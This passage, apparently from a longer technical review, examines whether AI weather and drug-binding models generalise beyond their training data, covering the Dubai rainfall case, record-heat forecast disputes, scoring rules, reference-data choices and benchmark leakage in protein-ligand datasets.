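*FAST-ML* (2026), a very different model, combines a network with physical equations for how a cyclone strengthens. It also did well across oceans, performing strongly on Pacific storms that its developers had kept out of training.

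### The 2024 Dubai rainfall

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, the storm's heaviest 12-hour rainfall, averaged over a box 100 km across, was 60 mm. The highest such average in that box during the training period of two AI weather models, GraphCast and FuXi, was 33 mm.

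GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead. Even eight days ahead it forecast about 41 mm, more than any local rainfall in its training data. FuXi got the timing and place right but forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead, and 44 mm one day ahead.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a network could forecast such an event. In extrapolation, the network learns from weaker events of the same kind and predicts a stronger one. In what the paper calls translocation, it learns from events elsewhere that were just as strong or stronger. The Dubai storm had many such counterparts in the training data. Between 20 and 50 degrees north, similar storms had brought up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The amount of moisture moving north over Dubai was also unprecedented there, but not in the wider region.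 Similarly, floods on wet river catchments help a network forecast larger flows on dry ones.

Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast succeeded by translocation. Their evidence is indirect, because they lacked the resources to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms. Instead, they calculated how strongly small changes in the weather at each place would affect the next six-hour rainfall forecast for Dubai. Places from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some effect. This is weak support for translocation, since a forecast can depend on distant weather even if the network didn't learn from distant storms. GraphCast also uses the same weights everywhere on the globe, so what it learns in one region could improve forecasts in another even if each forecast used only local weather. The cyclone experiment is much better evidence of transfer between regions.

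The test for extrapolation used the five heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained heavier rain. A model that can't reproduce extremes inside its training range is unlikely to extrapolate beyond it, but this error may have another cause.

That cause is the training objective. Suppose 60 mm of rain is equally likely to fall on either of two neighbouring grid squares. A forecast of 60 mm on one square has a squared error of zero if it is right and $60^2 + 60^2 = 7{,}200$ if it is wrong, or 3,600 on average. A forecast of 30 mm on both squares always has an error of $30^2 + 30^2 = 1{,}800$. Training on squared error thus favours forecasts that spread the rain out and lower the peak, especially several days ahead, when the exact place is uncertain.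 FuXi's forecasts for Dubai fit this explanation, because the forecast peak was much higher one day ahead than five days ahead, although the storm was equally rare in both cases.

### A storm generator with its extremes withheld

Another experiment that withheld the strongest storms had a more encouraging result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained the network StormGen on ten years of hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas. StormGen takes the first hours of a storm and a description of the storm the user wants, and generates possible versions of the remaining hours.

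Tsao and colleagues withheld from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each, starting from the storm's real opening rainfall. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions were within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak, and this share did not fall systematically with storm severity.

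This is evidence against a general rule that neural networks cannot produce anything more extreme than their training data. But it does not overturn the FourCastNet result, because the tasks differ. Tsao and colleagues told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, but did not tell it how long or intense the real one had been. FourCastNet received only the current weather and had to predict whether the storm would become extreme. StormGen's withheld storms were also defined by their combination of duration and peak, so some may have paired a duration and a peak that each appeared separately in training.

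One of the withheld storms was Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen generated 64 continuations from a single hour of rain. Their median rainfall over two Houston watersheds for the next 24 hours was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. StormGen's storms tend to be too long and too wet, and Tsao and colleagues say their frequency and size need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such storms occur.

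*Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) analysed 10,560 years of artificial weather generated by a network trained on ERA5, and found rainfall and temperature extremes outside the range of the training data. This network is therefore probably not limited to the extremes it was trained on, but the finding does not show that it produces such extremes at the right rate. If the extremes exceeded only local records, the network could also have produced them by translocation, applying what it learned from similar extremes in other regions.

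### The benchmark of 178 cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues tested newer AI models that produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that represents the uncertainty. They compared these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones of Category 1 and above, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025.

To score the forecasts of a storm's location, they turned the positions in each ensemble into a probability map and looked up the density at the storm's actual position. They left out storms that appeared in too few of the forecasts. On the earlier storms, a model called GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble in 68% of cases, and FourCastNet 3, a successor to FourCastNet, did so in 58%. On the 2025 storms, a newer model called FGN beat the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases.

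In 2025, the AI models FGN and GenCast still underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Part of the reason may be that the AI models were trained on ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds. The 2025 versions were trained further on ECMWF's operational data, which have stronger winds, but their forecast intensities remained closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 is the cause.

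The forecasts did reproduce the tendency for lower pressure to come with stronger wind. The rank correlation between pressure and wind was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational data. A model can evidently learn how a cyclone's wind and pressure are related and still forecast storms that are too weak.

Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, found that a simple correction to the output of ECMWF's AI model makes its forecasts of cyclone intensity competitive with the best operational ones. Much of the model's error in intensity is therefore regular enough to correct after the model has run, at least for the kinds of storm they tested.

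Chalumeau and colleagues used models that had already trained on decades of strong cyclones and did not retrain any without them, so their benchmark does not repeat the removal experiment. It measures how well AI models forecast new storms of a familiar kind. Those models predicted tracks well but made storms too weak, as did the FourCastNet trained on the full data. To challenge the removal result directly, someone would have to train a model such as FGN without Category 3 to 5 storms and find that it could still forecast a Category 5.

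### Simulated storms as training data

If no ocean has yet had a storm of the required strength, the missing examples have to come from simulation. Giving more weight to rare storms during training can't help when there are none in the data.

Ordinary simulations seldom produce the most extreme storms. Researchers can produce more of them with rare-event sampling, in which they run many simulations at once, drop those heading for ordinary weather and make slightly altered copies of those heading for an extreme. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines this method with an AI emulator. Sun and colleagues propose using a fast AI model to pick the promising simulations, then adding the storms from the physics-based model to the AI model's training data.

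*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) instead starts from a real storm and searches for small changes to the earlier weather that would have made it much worse. Hakim and Agrawal turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which went north to Canada, into a storm that turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes came close. They suggest using such storms as training data, but their model's grid is too coarse to show the core of a hurricane, and they do not know how much this affects the result.

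*Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes HiRO-ACEv2, a network trained entirely on weather from a physics-based simulation with a 3 km grid. The network closely matches the simulation's distribution of rain and near-surface wind up to the 99.9999th percentile, which only one value in a million exceeds, and broadly follows its distribution of cyclone intensities. Its developers also changed how they sampled the data and weighted the errors, so these results are not due to the simulated data alone. They compared the network with the same simulation it had learned from, which makes this an in-distribution test of extremes.

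It is still unclear whether training on simulated extremes would improve forecasts of real storms stronger than any on record. Messori and colleagues list training on simulations of warmer climates among the largely untested remedies.

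## The dispute over forecasts of record heat

Retraining a weather network without its strongest storms takes a lot of computing. Researchers can test extrapolation with less computing by checking how well existing networks forecast weather that broke a record after their training data ended. Those who did this in 2026 reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tested different kinds of network and partly because they scored the forecasts differently.

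### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later value beyond these as a record. A January heat record is therefore a record only for January at that place, and may be far below a normal July temperature there.

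They checked twice a day through 2020 and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 of the cases they checked was a heat record. One heatwave can produce many heat records because each grid cell counts separately at each time.

The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic, meaning they give a single forecast instead of a set of possible ones. Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models forecast wind more accurately at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar.

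The AI forecasts tended to be too cool during heat records and too warm during cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, while those of HRES grew much less. The AI models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a "structural extrapolation problem" and behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. The researchers inferred this cap from the errors, whereas the ceiling of a river-flow LSTM can be calculated from its weights.

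Their explanation is that HRES solves physical equations that apply whether or not similar weather has occurred before, while the AI models rely only on patterns learned from past weather. As evidence, they point out that the bias appeared in all climate zones and seasons, even though heatwaves have different causes in different zones and seasons.

Testing only on events that turned out to be extreme favours a model that forecasts extremes too often, so they also ran a second comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This left far fewer cases, but HRES still had smaller errors. HRES also did better on a measure that counts false alarms as well as missed records.

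In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Tandon (2026) reports that Fischer called the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the study, noted in the same article that the three AI models belong to an older generation and that newer ones forecast a range of possible outcomes. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), the team proposed remedies including adding simulated extremes to the training data.

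### Why the best average forecast is too low

The squared-error objective that lowers the peaks of rainfall forecasts also lowers forecasts of extreme heat. Suppose the weather a week from now has two equally likely outcomes for a town, 38 °C and 44 °C. A deterministic network has to give one number, $c$. Its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c-38)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c-44)^2 = (c-41)^2 + 9$$

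The average squared error is smallest at $c = 41$, so the network learns to forecast 41 °C. This forecast is always 3 degrees off, too low on 44 °C days and too high on 38 °C days. If the town's record is 42 °C, the network never forecasts a record in this situation, although half of such days break it. Unlimited training data would not help, because 41 would still give the smallest error.

In their October reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued mainly that comparing a deterministic AI model with HRES confuses the type of forecast with its quality. The AI model estimates the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES is one run of a physics-based model and represents one possible outcome.

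The argument explains why the AI models forecast too few records. A physics-based run that gave 38 °C on half of these days and 44 °C on the other half would forecast the right number of records. But the argument does not explain why HRES had smaller errors. If the run's forecasts were unrelated to the actual temperatures, then on the days that reached 44 °C they would be 3 degrees too low on average, the same as the network's. Their root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) would be 4.2 degrees, compared with 3 for the network. HRES must therefore have had better information about the coming weather, a tendency to forecast extremes, or an easier test.

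The effect of lead time is also hard to reconcile with this argument. Averaging should matter most at long lead times, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at short ones.

However, the data also weaken the claim that the AI models failed because they could not extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues also tested the operational version of GraphCast, which had received extra training on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year, 2020. This version still underestimated records, and it can't have done so because those events were missing from its training data. The overlap should also have helped GraphCast, so the better result for HRES is harder to dismiss.

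### Choosing events by their outcome

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to show what goes wrong when a test includes only extreme outcomes. The simulation generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecast was the predictable part alone, which is the best forecast possible. Another was the predictable part plus 2.5 every time.

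Over all the outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the exaggerated one. On the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the best forecast and 1.61 for the exaggerated one. A test on extreme outcomes alone would therefore have ranked the exaggerated forecast above the best one. The problem disappeared when most of the outcome was predictable, so it should matter less for a forecast one day ahead than for one ten days ahead.

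Selection can also produce errors that grow with the size of the record, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that this can happen even with an ideal forecast of the average. Suppose the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the forecast is always that mean. Days above 40 °C average 41.1 °C, so the forecast for those days is on average 3.1 °C too low. It is 4.7 °C too low for days above 42 °C and 6.6 °C too low for days above 44 °C. The error grows almost linearly, although the forecast has no cap.

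The AI models' growing errors are therefore weak evidence of a cap. The contrast with HRES is better evidence, because selecting cases by outcome affects HRES's errors too.

### Scores that count every day

A fairer test asks for probabilities and includes the days without a record. The Brier score does this for a yes-or-no event. If a model gives a record the probability $p$, its score is $(p-1)^2$ when the record occurs and $p^2$ when it does not, and lower is better. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

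$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is smallest when $p = q$, so exaggerating the probability makes the score worse on average.

The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes beyond the record. The threshold-weighted CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) takes this into account:

$$\int_{t}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $t$ is the old record, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a temperature of $z$ or lower, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual temperature $y$ is $z$ or lower and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the squared errors in these probabilities for every temperature above the old record. The ordinary CRPS does the same over all temperatures.

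In the example with a record of 42 °C, the scores are:

| Forecast | Brier score if 44 °C occurs | Brier score if 38 °C occurs | Average Brier score | Weighted CRPS if 44 °C occurs | Weighted CRPS if 38 °C occurs | Average weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 41 °C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 44 °C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

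Always forecasting 44 °C gets a perfect score on record days alone, but over all days the forecast with the correct probabilities scores best under both rules. This holds because the threshold comes from past data and does not depend on what happened in the test year.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied the weighted CRPS to deterministic models. They first used the same statistical method to turn each model's forecasts into probabilities, based on what happened when that model forecast similar values. For example, if 44 °C follows half of a model's forecasts of 41 °C, a forecast of 41 °C becomes a 50% chance of 44 °C. On the monthly records of 2020, GraphCast then did better than HRES for every weather variable and lead time tested. Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same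 outcomes they scored, so this result measures how much information the forecasts contain, not how accurate those probabilities would have been at the time.

They also report more mixed results from a parallel study, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). It compared HRES with the AI models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on forecasts for 2022, a year that was in none of the models' training data. Every model started from the same weather data, and the researchers scored them against the same data. HRES did best when the test included only observed records. When the researchers converted the forecasts to probabilities and counted every case, HRES was still best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. Under another score that emphasised extremes, the AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

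Some of HRES's advantage over deterministic AI models at short lead times therefore seems to be real. It also fits earlier work, described by Messori and colleagues, on the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather at short lead times during the heatwave, but not in ordinary summers.

### AI ensembles on the records of 2022

An AI ensemble can represent both 38 °C and 44 °C, because its members can differ. FGN learns to do this by training on the ordinary CRPS, which can also be written as

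$$\mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two randomly chosen members and $y$ is the actual temperature. In the example, an ensemble with every member at 41 °C scores 3. If half the members are at 38 °C and half at 44 °C, the first term is still 3, but the second term subtracts 1.5, so the score is 1.5. Training therefore favours members that cover both outcomes. GenCast takes another approach and learns to turn random noise into possible weather states, one for each member.

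Wessel and colleagues compared these two models' forecasts of heat over land in 2022 with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a version of the ensemble that they had corrected statistically using its errors from earlier years, as weather services often do. A record again meant a value beyond the ERA5 extremes of 1979 to 2017, but this time for the same hour of the day.

| | ECMWF ensemble | Corrected ECMWF ensemble | GenCast | FGN |
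|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of records hotter than every member, 12 to 120 hours ahead | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score for records, 72 hours ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each one the forecasts implied, 72 hours ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The second row gives the reduction in the Brier score compared with the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble. Improvements in the weighted CRPS were similar, at about 20% for GenCast and 22% to 24% for FGN.

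The last row measures calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. About 50% more records occurred than the ECMWF ensemble's probabilities implied, while the probabilities from both AI models implied close to the right number.

The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but it forecast far too many. An ensemble can avoid misses simply by having a wide spread, so the share of missed records in the first row needs to be read together with the scores that count false alarms.

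In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than any member of the ECMWF ensemble had forecast, even twelve hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, especially GenCast, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value. GenCast's advantage was much smaller in Australia and in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, where its improvement on records was only 1% to 2%, compared with 9% to 12% for FGN.

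Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how well four AI ensembles forecast the weather of 2022 two to ten days ahead. The ensembles were FGN, GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast), ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. They took their records from 1979 to 2021, and also moved the threshold beyond each record in steps to test far more extreme heat, cold and wind. The size of the steps depended on how much the month's extreme at each place normally varies from year to year.

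When scored against ERA5, all four models did better than the ECMWF ensemble on heat and cold records. Two days ahead, they improved the weighted CRPS by 18% to 34% for heat and by 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the improvements were only 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

For heat, the AI models' advantage over the ECMWF ensemble grew as the threshold rose, and at two standard deviations beyond the record it was 55% to 62% two days ahead. A cap would be expected to have the opposite effect, but there were only 28 such cases over land in the whole year, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from cases where no such heat occurred. The ECMWF ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened in ERA5, so the AI models gained mainly by giving fewer false alarms. On the 28 actual cases, FGN's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse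 than the ECMWF ensemble's. Counting only cases where the heat occurred favours an ensemble that forecasts too much extreme heat, but the 55% to 62% advantage is still not evidence of better forecasts when such heat arrives.

The evidence for cold is more direct. All four AI models had better weighted scores than the ECMWF ensemble in two-day forecasts of the cases of extreme cold that occurred at two standard deviations beyond the record.

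The models were weakest on wind. Two days ahead, three of them improved on the ECMWF ensemble's weighted CRPS for wind records by 16% to 19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse than the ensemble. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, FGN and U-Cast were each about 5% worse, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

### Which data count as the truth

Researchers also have to choose a reference to score the forecasts against. Most use either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the current weather from which HRES starts. The operational analysis comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model with a finer grid, and the two references often contain different records. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records over land in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

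Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of deterministic models for 2020 on a coarser grid. They chose the heat records using ERA5 and then changed only the data against which they measured the errors. The table gives root mean square errors in degrees, two days ahead:

| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
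| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES ranks worst of the four against one reference and best against the other. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. This is common practice, since it scores each model against the data it started from. In the table, this sets GraphCast's 1.42 against 0.87 for HRES, which makes HRES look much better.

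The check that selects events from the forecasts has the same weakness. Where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, GraphCast had the smaller error when measured against ERA5 (1.07 degrees, compared with 1.31 for HRES), but HRES had the smaller error when measured against the operational analysis (0.90 degrees, compared with 1.09 for GraphCast).

Some of what Zhang and colleagues found still holds despite these reversals. The GraphCast in the table started from ERA5. They also tested the operational version, which was trained on the operational analysis, and scored it against that analysis. HRES still did better on the records. For wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models on observed records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used, although the events in these tests were still selected by their outcome.

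The choice of reference also affects the results for AI ensembles. The improvements in the table of ensembles were measured against the operational analysis. Against ERA5, GenCast and FGN lost much of their advantage, and the ECMWF ensemble had a better Brier score for records 72 hours ahead. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the reverse for the three models in their test that were trained only on ERA5, which beat the ECMWF ensemble on heat records against ERA5 but were generally worse against the operational analysis, except at higher thresholds.

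Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both references also use station measurements. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations, each with its own past records. FGN improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the ECMWF ensemble. These results are the best evidence that the AI advantage on heat is real, though at 72 hours the advantage is less than half as large as it is when measured against the operational analysis.

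### Local records and recent training data

Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models are better at forecasting records. Their review covers only journal articles, and most of those on records tested deterministic models, so it does not establish whether the conclusion holds for ensembles.

The evidence for ensembles comes mainly from 2022. That was the third La Niña year in a row, which helps to explain why there were few heat records near the equator. ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. Results for other years and for the current ECMWF system could differ.

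FGN trained on weather up to 2021, which may explain part of its success but can't explain all of it. A temperature in 2022 could break the 1979–2017 record that Wessel and colleagues used and still be lower than one in FGN's training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues used records up to 2021, which removes this problem, and FGN still did better than the ECMWF ensemble on those records when scored against ERA5. GenCast-mini also did better than the ensemble on heat and cold records in that comparison, although its training data ended in 2018.

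Another result separates the effect of the training objective from that of the data more clearly. Wessel and colleagues found that a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 outperformed the ECMWF ensemble on the heat records of 2020, the main test year for Zhang and colleagues, when they scored both against ERA5. GraphCast had learned from much the same historical data. Using ERA5 as the reference favours GenCast, but the result suggests that ERA5 contains enough information for useful forecasts of local records if the model learns to predict a range of outcomes.

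None of these tests shows that an AI model can forecast heat unlike anything in its training data. Britain first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but such days are familiar in southern Spain, and a March record in India may be an ordinary temperature there in May. A global network could forecast both by translocation, using what it learned from other places or months. FourCastNet faced a harder test when its training data had no strong cyclones from any ocean. Wessel and colleagues suggest similar experiments for AI models generally. For heat, this would mean removing the hottest days everywhere from the training data, not only where researchers test the forecasts.

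## Predicting how drugs bind to proteins unlike those in the database

The proposed experiment on heat would remove from the training data every case similar to the test cases. Researchers who predict how drugs bind to proteins have already tried this, because their usual tests turned out to contain near-copies of the training examples.

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, usually in a hollow on its surface called a pocket or binding site. The protein and attached molecule form a complex. Drug developers want to predict two properties of a complex before anyone makes the molecule.

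One prediction is where each of the molecule's atoms sits in the pocket. The error is the root mean square distance between the atoms' predicted and actual positions, and researchers usually count anything below 2 ångströms (Å) as a success. For comparison, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

The other property is binding strength. Chemists measure the concentration $K$, in moles per litre, at which the molecule fills half the pockets, and report it as $\text{p}K = -\log_{10} K$. A molecule that fills half the pockets at a millionth of a mole per litre has a pK of 6, and one that does so at a billionth has a pK of 9. An error of one pK unit is therefore a tenfold error in concentration.

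Networks for both tasks learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. The archive is large but repetitive, because chemists developing a drug often measure many variants of one molecule in the same protein. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 high-quality complexes released after September 2021. The largest group of similar complexes had 171 structures of the coronavirus main protease with different molecules attached, and the next largest had 136 structures of protein kinases. But most drug-like molecules appear in few different pockets, so molecule and pocket are often confounded, like the cows and the grass.

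### How near-copies inflate a test score

Suppose a test has 100 complexes, and 50 of them have a near-copy in the training data. One network copies the binding strength of the near-copy when there is one and otherwise guesses the average. Another has learned something general about binding. With invented errors in pK units, the results are:

| Network | Error on the 50 with a near-copy | Error on the 50 without | Error on the whole test |
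|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.46 |
| Has learned something general | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

The errors are root mean square errors, so the last column is not a simple average. The copying network scores best on the test, although it would be useless for a new kind of protein.

Researchers train most binding-strength networks on PDBbind, a collection of 19,443 protein-molecule complexes with measured binding strengths, and test them on the 285 complexes in the CASF-2016 benchmark. The developers keep the test complexes out of training, but *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* reports that all of the test proteins and a third of the test molecules also occur in the training data, in other combinations.

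Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, searched for near-copies by comparing whole complexes. They counted a training complex as a near-copy of a test complex if

$$\text{TM} > 0.8, \qquad T + (1 - r) > 0.8, \qquad |\Delta \text{p}K| \le 1$$

The TM score compares the shapes of the two proteins, and $T$ compares the chemical structures of the two molecules. Both equal 1 for a perfect match. The distance $r$, in ångströms, is how far apart the molecules lie when the proteins are placed on top of each other. Under this rule, identical molecules can be up to 1.2 Å apart, but molecules with a $T$ of 0.6 can be only up to 0.8 Å apart. By this standard, 49% of the test complexes had a near-copy in PDBbind.

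Graber and colleagues made a cleaner training set, CleanSplit, by first removing 711 training complexes. These were the near-copies, plus complexes that had almost the same molecule as a test complex and a similar binding strength. The researchers then removed another 1,451 to break up groups of near-copies within the training data, which left about 16,500 complexes.

They retrained two published networks, Pafnucy and GenScore, and their own new network, GEMS. They also tried a method without learning, which averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training complexes. The table gives errors on CASF-2016 in pK units.

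| Method | With all of PDBbind | With CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five complexes with the most similar molecules | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

When they could search all of PDBbind, the look-up methods were competitive with some published networks. Pafnucy's typical error rose from a factor of about 11 to about 30 when it was trained on CleanSplit. GenScore lost much less accuracy and ended at 1.362. Graber and colleagues suspect that leakage has inflated the scores of many other published networks, but they could not retrain most of them because code, instructions or data were missing.

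Graber and colleagues also reported GEMS's error on the 144 test complexes that never had a near-copy. The first column below gives the approximate errors on the other 141, calculated from the totals.

| GEMS trained on | 141 complexes with a near-copy in PDBbind | 144 complexes without one |
|---|---|---|
| All of PDBbind | 0.88 | 1.483 |
| CleanSplit | 1.24 | 1.367 |

Removing 12% of the training data made GEMS worse on test cases whose answers it could previously copy, as expected, but somewhat better on the others. Graber and colleagues found that breaking up the groups of near-copies consistently improved the test scores. A smaller but more varied training set was therefore modestly more useful here.

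Data from outside PDBbind also helped. GEMS at first did much worse when trained on CleanSplit, and recovered only after the researchers redesigned it and used language models for biology and chemistry to add descriptions of the proteins and molecules. The same descriptions did not improve the test score when GEMS was trained on all of PDBbind.

CleanSplit's definition of a near-copy has a weakness, because it depends on binding strength, which is what the network has to predict. A training complex that looks almost identical to a test complex stays in the training set if it binds more than ten times as strongly or weakly. The researchers kept such complexes because they can teach a network which small changes matter. But a network that copies their binding strengths will be wrong by more than one unit (a factor of ten), so some of the rise in error may come from this selection. The 144 complexes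 "without a near-copy" have the same problem.

Before CleanSplit, *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) had already reorganised the same collection to reduce leakage, and *GRIPHIN*, a more recent network, was tested on both versions. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) instead built tests that imitate work on a protein with few known structures, and concluded that the usual benchmarks do not reflect how hard this is.

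### Scoring well without the interaction

Binding depends on how the molecule and the protein fit together, but a network can often predict binding strength well without using the fit. Suppose most training molecules of one chemical family came from a successful drug project and have a pK near 9, while those of another family bind weakly, with a pK near 4. A network that recognises the family can then predict the binding strength without any information about the protein.

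Graber and colleagues tested for this by deleting the protein from the data and retraining GEMS. Without the protein, its error was 1.424 when trained on all of PDBbind, which is lower than that of several published networks that had the protein, and 1.572 when trained on CleanSplit. They took this as evidence that GEMS trained on CleanSplit uses the interaction. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because deleting the protein added about 0.26 to the error with CleanSplit, not much more than the 0.20 or so it added with PDBbind. Even with CleanSplit, GEMS made better predictions from the molecule alone than a lookup of the five most similar complexes did.

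A network whose predictions depend on both the protein and the molecule may still ignore how well they fit together. It could learn one number for each protein and another for each molecule, then add the two. Such a network would rank any set of molecules in the same order for every protein, so it would be useless for finding a drug that binds to one protein and not to others.

### Position: Runs N' Poses

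The best-known network for predicting positions is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024. Its inputs are the protein's amino acid sequence, the sequences of related proteins and the molecule's chemical structure. It starts with atoms in random places and moves them step by step until they form a complex. Researchers call this co-folding because the network predicts the protein's shape and the molecule's position together.

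AlphaFold 3 predicted 80.5% of positions to within 2 Å on PoseBusters, a common test, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of its complexes were similar to ones in the training data.

They turned their own 2,600 complexes into a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, which sorts complexes by similarity to the training data. For each complex, they computed

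$$\text{similarity} = \text{overlap of the molecules} \times \text{share of the pocket in common}$$

and used the highest value for any training complex, on a scale from 0 to 100. If two molecules overlap by 80% but the proteins share only half of the pocket, the similarity is 40. A prediction was a success if the molecule was within 2 Å and the contacts between molecule and protein were also accurate.

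AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, all did well on familiar complexes and worse as the complexes became less familiar. In the least similar group, with similarity scores from 0 to 20, AlphaFold 3's success rate was 23.3% in one later comparison and 28.9% in another. These figures are consistent because the group is small. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a version of the benchmark without the most common kinds of molecule, has only 76 complexes in this group, compared with 477 in the most similar one.

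Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether dissimilar complexes are simply harder to predict. They gave conventional docking software the protein's true shape and the pocket's location, and the software placed the molecule using physics-based formulas. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes are not unusually difficult in physical terms. The co-folding networks usually found the right pocket, but more often failed because the molecule took an unfamiliar position in a familiar pocket.

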